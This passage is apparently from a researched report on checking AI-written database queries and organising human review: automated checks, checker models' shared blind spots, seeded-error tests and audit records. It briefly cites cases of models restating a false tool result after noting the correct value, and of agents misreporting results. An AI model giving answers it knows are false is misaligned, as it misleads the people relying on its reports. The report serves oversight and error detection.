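Their own system, RADAR, records the inputs and results of each step and compares new steps with this record. If the complete list of countries in a column is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the list. It doesn't reject the filter if it has seen only some of the values. Another rule stops an agent from merging two tables without specifying which rows match. DS-STAR merged two top-five rankings this way and produced 25 rows instead of five.

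On 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR produced 405 silent errors and RADAR produced 289. The two systems differ in more than their checks, so switching off the checks within RADAR is a fairer test. Doing so raised RADAR's silent errors to 377.

The checks were much better at finding faulty transformations, such as a bad merge, than wrong choices of records or scope. Faulty transformations affected 12.4% of DS-STAR's delivered results and 3.7% of RADAR's, while wrong choices of records or scope affected 17.6% and 15.6% respectively. In the incident register, RADAR's rule would stop a filter for the severity "serious", because no incident has that rating. It would allow a filter for "high" alone, because "high" is a real value and the rule cannot detect that "critical" should be included too.

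Rules based on the wording of a question have similar limits. *PV-SQL* (2026) describes a check that looks for an instruction to remove or group duplicates when the question contains a word such as "unique" or "different". If an investigator asked how many different serious incidents system A had, this check would flag the row count of 5 but pass the distinct count of 3, which still omits incident 4.

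### Agreement among several queries

A tool can also write several queries for the same question and trust the answer if most of them agree. Richardson tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, then scoring the most common one. The table uses the same measure as the HEROSQL results, and guessing scores 50% on that measure.

| Evidence that a query is right | Right query scores higher than wrong one |
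|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50.0% |
| Several queries return the same result | 61.3% |
| Several queries are identical | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the query | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 77.6% |

Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, but it mainly measures consistency. A model that misreads "serious" as "high" may do so in all eight queries. Richardson found no level of agreement that picked out a group of answers with a low error rate. Matching results were weaker evidence than matching queries, perhaps because different faults can produce the same number, as two faults do in the incident register.

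That a query runs and returns rows was no evidence at all that it was right. This is the only evidence many analysts have.

### Comparing the stated plan with the query

People who cannot read a query usually rely on the model's description of it, so it helps if a program checks that the two match. Dutta and Moharir propose that the model first write an "execution contract", a fixed-form description of its intended calculation that lists the tables, the columns used to match rows, the filters, the grouping and the formula. A program then checks whether the query contains each item. They also recommend, but did not test, having the model commit to the contract before it sees any data, so that it can't adjust the plan to suit a result.

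In the experiment described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered the 100 questions after writing a short summary in plain English, and again after writing a contract. With a summary, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary, so about one in five of the queries that ran failed this comparison. With a contract, all 82 queries that ran passed it.

The contract did not clearly make the answers more reliable. With a contract, 11 of the 24 right answers failed the check of the underlying computation, compared with 13 of 22 with a summary and 11 of 20 with the plain prompt. These samples are too small to rank the methods.

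A plan and a query can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. If the contract requires joining incidents to actions, and the query does so, the check passes even though incident 4 is still missing. But an investigator who cannot read SQL can read the contract and ask why a count of incidents needs the actions table. *TraceSQL* (2026) describes a checker that keeps the evidence behind each verdict, which a later reviewer could examine in a similar way.

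### Shared blind spots

AI models can detect wrong queries much better than the Google figures suggest, at least when the mistakes come from older systems. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,018 BIRD queries, of which 999 were wrong. The models caught 67% to 87% of the wrong queries but also rejected 14% to 39% of the correct ones. Liu and colleagues had first removed faulty reference queries, so errors in the benchmark distort their results less. Some of the wrong queries also came from older text-to-SQL systems and may have been easier to recognise.

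When the models had to name the type of error, they tended to fail on the same types.

| Type of error | Cases in which a model named it |
|---|---|
| Missing condition that the question states | 36–71% |
| Missing condition that the question only implies | 0–14% |
| Missing or unneeded removal of duplicates | 0–7% |
| Wrong type of join | 0% for all six models |

A model can reject a query without correctly naming its fault, and some of these types had few examples. But the weak areas include all three faults in the incident register: the inner join, the unstated definition of "serious" and the repeated rows.

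Adding more checks helps less when they miss the same errors. If the three Google checks missed errors independently, together they would miss 30.3% of the wrong queries (0.775 × 0.658 × 0.595), but they missed 36.4%. The critique and the back-translation, which both depend on a model reading SQL, together missed 60.3% instead of the expected 51.0%. The critique and the tiny-database test together missed 46.3%, almost exactly the expected 46.1%.

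This suggests that running a query on invented records adds more to a critique than a second reading does. The evidence is rough, because the published rates for combined checks don't entirely fit the rates for separate ones. For example, the critique and the tiny-database test together reject 25.0% of correct queries, which is more than the sum of their separate rates, 23.1%. Alrashed and colleagues conclude that their checks err almost independently, but they base this mainly on false rejections by the back-translation and the tiny-database test.

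### Models that trust faulty tools

A checker that relies on another program's output can accept that program's mistakes. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from three kinds of tool. The models repeated the false result in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another AI model and 35.5% when it came from an arithmetic program. Even on arithmetic problems they could solve without the tool, they repeated the false result a third of the time. Some models questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even stated the right value, but still gave the user the false one. The models repeated fewer false results from all three tools when they were instructed to verify them.

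In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found the same weakness in agents that analyse data. In one example, a tool reports the correct highest revenue but attaches it to the wrong store. Such errors lowered the share of tasks agents completed correctly by 26 to 39 percentage points.

A second attempt helped when the agent had access to accurate data. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89% of the tasks in one attempt and 100% when it started again from scratch and gave its second answer. When the agent also received its first answer and had to verify it, it completed 90%. This figure may understate the value of verification, because human graders scored the two methods equally on a sample of 20 tasks. When the second attempt encountered the same false data, it failed in all 48 runs.

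False reassurance may mislead models more easily than false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models review program code with notes from an automated analysis. False notes that a necessary safeguard was present lowered the models' detection rate for real faults by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. Checking each note in a separate session raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

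These experiments did not test checkers for database queries, but they support hiding the first model's explanation from such a checker. A statement like "this query counts every serious incident once" is the kind of assurance the code reviewers accepted too easily. The Google back-translation already follows this principle by hiding the original question from the session that translates the query.

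### A checker from a different model family

A model may overlook mistakes it would make itself, which is a reason to use a checker from another company. Richardson tests this most directly. The queries came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hardly better at judging them than OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 77.6% against 77.0% on the measure in the table. But the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.43, so they often disagreed about which queries were doubtful. Combining them raised the result to 82.2%, a gain over GPT-4o alone that is too large to attribute to chance.

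Some of that gain may come from having two judges, since two models from the same company might also do better together than either does alone. Richardson's result therefore supports adding a checker from another family more than replacing one checker with another.

The checker also needs to be strong enough to judge the queries it is given. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.4% when judging its own queries but only 67.7% when judging those from GPT-4.1-mini, a better query writer. If an organisation upgrades its query-writing model but keeps the old checker, the checker may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

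An organisation with thousands of checked queries could train its own checker. Richardson trained several on 6,400 examples, and they scored between 77% and 80% on databases they had seen in training, about as well as the large models. Their scores fell to about 66% on new databases. Such a checker might suit a permanent incident register but not investigations that each use a different company's records.

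A checker from a different model family offers little protection against mistakes that most models make, such as choosing the same reading of an ambiguous question or overlooking a wrong type of join. To catch these errors, the checker needs information that the models don't supply reliably, such as a written definition of "serious" or a test database in which one incident has no follow-up.

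## Organising human review and measuring what it misses

A person has to supply any written definition or test record, and also decides whether an answer goes into the report. Organisations can support this review by giving analysts tools that make checking easier, showing them warnings, or asking them to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. For data queries, researchers have mainly tested the tools. The main trials of the other two methods used tasks such as logic questions and medical decisions, so their results may not apply to database answers.

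### General warnings

The easiest arrangement to set up is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false AI answers and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it cites, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

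Bo, Wan and Anderson got a better result on one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 US adults two logic questions from a law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and a second saw advice ending with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

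| Form of the advice | Logic: bad advice rejected | Logic: good advice rejected | Estimates: bad advice rejected | Estimates: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 39% | 20% |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 47% | 26% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 42% | 20% |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 55% | 55% |

(For the estimates, a person rejected the advice by moving no more than halfway towards it.)

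The reminder was the only intervention that improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice by more than chance would explain, and it did so only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). It also took hardly any extra time. Leaving out the final answer made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, and nearly doubled the time they spent on the estimates.

Each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a permanent notice. A more specific warning might stay effective for longer. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in three fields in which people found more errors after reading where the AI tends to fail. For a text-to-SQL tool, such a warning might be "counts sometimes leave out incidents without follow-up". Virk and Liu did study data analysis, but they warned every participant, so we can't tell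 from their results what the warning achieved.

### Writing down an estimate first

A reviewer who records an estimate before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), earlier experiments on single decisions found that withholding the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to a judgement first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three broadly similar methods failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

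The trial by Bo and colleagues also shows the limits of recording a first answer. All participants did so, yet on the logic questions, those who disagreed with plain bad advice still adopted it 56% of the time. They had little reason to trust their own answers, since they got only 36% of those questions right alone. An investigator whose estimate comes from the case file has more reason to trust it.

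In another experiment, some people kept their correct first answer but added AI text that contradicted it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write 272 replies to staff questions with AI drafts, some of which contained invented statements. They tested three ways of making people think first, one of which was to have them write their own reply before seeing the draft. These improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the invented statements. A reviewer should therefore have to explain any gap between their own estimate and the AI's figure before accepting either.

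The method takes time, and people may resent it. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their own answer than on the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A rough range, such as "4 to 6 serious incidents", takes much less work than a full answer and will still expose many errors.

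An organisation can also use recorded estimates to count how often its reviewers give up a correct first judgement for a wrong AI answer. Rosbach and colleagues made this count with pathologists.

### Easier checks

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. The evidence from data queries is mixed. SQLucid's editable steps helped people in one trial, but none of the interfaces that Ning and colleagues tested clearly helped.

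Rejecting an answer should be easy too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They measured performance on seven, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

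That extra step led people to accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones, so their accuracy hardly changed (68% with the step and 66% without). In an investigation, a wrong figure usually does more harm than a delayed one. Reviewers should therefore be able to flag an answer and pass it to a specialist without working out the right one themselves.

### Accountability for errors

The evidence on how accountability affects automation bias is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one of several factors that the bias appears to vary with. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies and finds that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check properly. But experts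 also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of knowledge.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, but it had no meaningful effect. The sum was small, and missing a bonus is much milder than having to answer for a false finding. Participants also lacked the knowledge to catch some errors. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Holding people responsible for that last kind of error won't help unless they also get training or access to a specialist.

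Courts and tribunals already hold organisations and professionals responsible for how they use AI output. Blanchard and colleagues cite a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misleading information, and courts that sanctioned lawyers for citing cases an AI had invented. Naming the person responsible for each figure takes almost no effort, but it is uncertain how many errors this prevents, and a reviewer who fears blame may reject more correct answers.

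### A second analyst who has not seen the answer

Researchers who use AI to write code seldom ask a colleague to review it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts of how researchers checked this code. Just over half mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

The second analyst should start from the question, without using the same tool or seeing the first answer, the query or the AI's explanation. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion.

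None of the trials described here measured how this arrangement affects data queries, but a calculation suggests what it could achieve. Suppose the tool and the second analyst each get 10% of answers wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, both get 810 right, exactly one of them is wrong on 180, and both are wrong on 10. Even if the wrong answers matched in all 10 cases, only 10 of the 820 matching answers (1.2%) would be wrong. The organisation pays for 1,000 extra analyses and has to settle at least 180 disagreements, including 90 where the tool was right.

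The method offers less protection when the analyst makes more mistakes. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people writing SQL by hand got 36% of the answers wrong on difficult questions. At that rate, up to 36 of 612 matching answers (5.9%) would be wrong, and at least 388 pairs would disagree. Assuming that errors are independent also makes the method look more reliable than it is, since both analysts may misread "serious" in the same way.

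A second analyst who receives the written specification can check whether the first query follows it. If the analyst receives only the investigator's original wording, they may also find that the question can be read another way, but more of the disagreements between the two analyses will then be about wording. Because of the cost, most organisations will probably reserve a second analysis for their most important findings.

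### Nine failures that reviewers passed

Even experts who examine an AI's queries miss some faults. In an Amazon study, *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (November 2026), Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues tested two AI agents that answer questions about supply-chain data. An expert on each agent judged its work in 36 test cases, 72 in total, and two colleagues helped with the ambiguous ones. AI evaluators then judged the same cases, and their objections led the human reviewers to change nine verdicts from pass to fail.

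Manual spot checks missed 9 of 33 known failures, or 27%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 9 of 72 known failures, or 12.5%, but 72 is the total number of test cases, including those without a failure. The true share may be higher, since the count excludes any failure that both the people and the AI evaluators missed.

The nine failures were of two kinds. In five, the agent used the wrong filter to select a section of the data, but the query still returned correct results. In the other four, the agent called a forecast "well-calibrated" when the data showed that it was consistently off in one direction. The reviewer did not know that measure well and accepted the agent's interpretation. The study therefore shows that an expert can pass a query because its result looks right, or an interpretation because the measure is unfamiliar. It does not show that experts overlook 27% of wrong numbers.

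Asking colleagues about ambiguous cases does little to catch silent errors, because they often don't look ambiguous. The best AI evaluator, which had access to the full record of each agent's steps, found 30 of the 33 failures and wrongly flagged 4 of the 39 sound cases. That would make it a useful second reviewer, although the human reviewers had corrected their verdicts after seeing what the evaluators flagged, which may have improved its results.

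### Which queries an expert should read

Few organisations have enough experts to read every query. In its guide *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, bases the depth of checking on how important the data are to the report, how strong the other evidence is, and how much harm an error could do. Organisations could use the same criteria to decide which generated queries experts should read first.

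An expert should read every query behind a published finding, including any earlier queries that selected the records for it. To judge whether data matter to a finding, GAO suggests asking whether the remaining evidence would be sufficient without them. Background figures may need checking too if they are sensitive or likely to attract scrutiny.

An expert should also read the query behind every null result that closes a line of inquiry, because nobody will return to the subject later and notice the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found an agent that tried to extract the last letter of a product code in a way its database did not support. The database returned an empty string instead of an error message, the query matched no rows, and the agent reported "no data found". The fault affected every product query that extracted the letter this way, and manual spot checks had not exposed it. It also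 helps to run the same query on a case that certainly exists. If a search for a product with known sales also finds nothing, the fault is in the query.

The expert reads a random sample of the remaining queries. A program should draw the sample, because an analyst who picks queries by hand will tend to choose the ones that already look doubtful. The expert should review doubtful queries too, but count them separately, because including them would distort the estimate of the overall error rate.

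Suppose an investigation has produced 400 queries, of which 30 support published findings and 10 returned null results that closed a line of inquiry. The expert reads all 40 of these and a random sample of 60 from the other 360. If each query takes 15 minutes, the review takes 25 hours, compared with 100 hours for reading all 400.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by placing known wrong answers among the real ones. An ordinary sample contains too few errors to measure this reliably. For example, in a sample of 100 items with two defects, missing one defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

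Suppose a supervisor adds 20 seeded errors to a batch of answers. The reviewers catch 11 of them, along with 6 real errors. Their catch rate on the seeded errors is 11/20, or 55%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 6 they found are 55% of the total, so the batch contained

6 ÷ (11/20) = 10.9

or about 11 real errors. Five of these are still in the batch.

With only 20 seeded errors, this is a rough estimate. Catching 11 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 32% to 77%. The batch would have contained about 19 real errors at 32%, with 13 undetected, and about 8 at 77%, with 2 undetected. Chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers happened to find, which widens the range further.

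The calculation depends on the seeded errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of misunderstandings of the rules. If the seeded errors were all misspelt numbers and the real errors were all misunderstandings of the rules, the supervisor would conclude that only one real error remained when there were about 13.

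Tests of AI reviewers have the same problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI model found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. But the flaws were large and of three kinds that the researchers had announced, and the one reversed effect the model missed was the smallest. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately put mistakes into data that people had extracted from documents. The AI reviewer caught only one of ten wrong publication dates and missed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped. Neither result is much evidence of how its model would do on other kinds of error.

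The best source of seeded errors is the tool's own past mistakes, such as those from a test on the organisation's records. Each should come with the tool's original explanation. The set should include omissions, which are easy to forget when inventing errors. For example, *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for reports on security alerts, used a report that dismissed an alert without explaining what had triggered it. For the incident register, a good seeded error is the count of 3 that leaves out incident 4.

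Adding seeded errors makes errors more common, which tends to make people better at finding them. If 200 answers contain 11 real errors, the error rate is 5.5%. Adding 20 answers with seeded errors raises it to 14%. Reviewers may then catch a larger share of errors than they usually do, which would make the estimate of remaining errors too low. Adding a few seeded errors at a time over several months reduces this effect and gives the organisation a larger total of seeded errors to base its estimate on.

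Someone who takes no part in the review should keep the list of seeded errors and remove every one before the answers reach a report. Reviewers can know that the organisation seeds errors without knowing where they are. The same person can also add answers known to be right and measure how often reviewers reject them.

### When an expert finds no errors

Finding no errors in a random sample does not mean there are none. If a share p of all answers is wrong, and the expert recognises every error, the chance of finding none in 60 random answers is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

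(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 4.9%. An error rate of almost 5% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size, which gives 5% here. (The earlier table of compatible error rates used a stricter limit of 2.5% at each end. By that standard the figure would be 6%.)

In the investigation with 400 queries, about 17 of the 360 from which the expert drew the sample could still be wrong. The result doesn't cover the other 40, which the expert read separately. To bring the limit on the error rate below 1%, the expert would need about 300 answers without an error, which is most of the 360.

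Experts also miss errors, which raises the upper limit on the true error rate. If an expert recognises only 73% of wrong answers and finds no errors in a sample of 60, the true error rate could still be as high as 6.7% (4.9% divided by 0.73). Adding known errors to the sample can show whether the expert's catch rate is close to 100%.

If the expert finds one error in the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%. The kind of error then matters more than the percentage. A misspelt name may affect one answer, but a join that drops incidents that had no follow-up may affect dozens. If the error is a join like this, the expert should search all the other queries for it before using any of their results.

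### The record behind a finding

Someone who doubts a published number should be able to find out how the investigator reached it. Suppose the investigator counted four serious incidents at system A in March, plus one incident not yet rated. The record for that count could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as specified | Incidents at system A rated high or critical, each counted once, from the start of 1 March until just before the start of 1 April, San Francisco time, with drills and duplicate reports excluded and unrated incidents reported separately |
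| Query | The full text that ran, with the name and version of the tool |
| Data version | A copy of the register from 9 a.m. on 2 April |
| Checks made | The analyst compared the total with the case file and read every incident at system A that the query left out. An expert read the query without seeing the tool's explanation. |
| Failures found | The first query returned 3 because a join dropped incident 4. The expert removed the join. |
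| Remaining uncertainty | One incident has no severity rating yet. The register can't show incidents that nobody reported. |

The data version matters because records change. If the company later rates the sixth incident as high, the same query will return 5, and a reader who doesn't know the date of the data could think the published 4 was a mistake. Listing the failures shows that the checks could detect faults, and lets later readers look for the same faults in related figures.

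Government auditors already keep similar records. GAO tells them to report the steps they took to assess the data, any concerns they had, and whether they judged the data reliable enough for the purpose. They must also document their plan, test results and decisions.

GAO is stricter than the record above about the data themselves. It recommends tracing a random sample of records between the paper files and the database, in a direction that depends on the concern. Tracing from the files to the database reveals incidents that nobody entered, so an investigator who suspects under-reporting should start with the files. Tracing from the database to the files reveals entries that are wrong or don't belong.

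The guide is weaker on faulty queries. It covers data that auditors extract themselves and includes testing a formula among its suggestions, but it dates from 2019, before AI models commonly wrote queries for people who couldn't read them. Most of the tests it lists examine the records, for example by searching for duplicates or impossible dates. A sound register would pass those tests even if the query then dropped incident 4. Auditors who use a text-to-SQL tool therefore also need to keep the query and have someone check it.

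GAO allows three verdicts on data: sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. The third would suit a null result from a query that no expert has read. GAO does not accept poor planning as a sufficient excuse for using data of undetermined reliability. Where data have known limitations, it suggests less exact wording, such as "at least $430,000". Similarly, an investigator who has four incidents rated serious and one unrated could write "at least four serious incidents".

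### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14, on human oversight, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard that output.

These obligations do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published a law amending the Act on 24 July 2026. The new starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm DLA Piper says these uses include law enforcement and the administration of justice, and that many of the rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

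A tool that counts incidents for a company's own safety team would probably not be high-risk under that list, but one that helps the police assess evidence might be. Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum catch rate. Making staff aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own, as the mixed results of general warnings suggest. The results of seeded-error tests would be better evidence of effective oversight than a record that staff attended training on automation bias.
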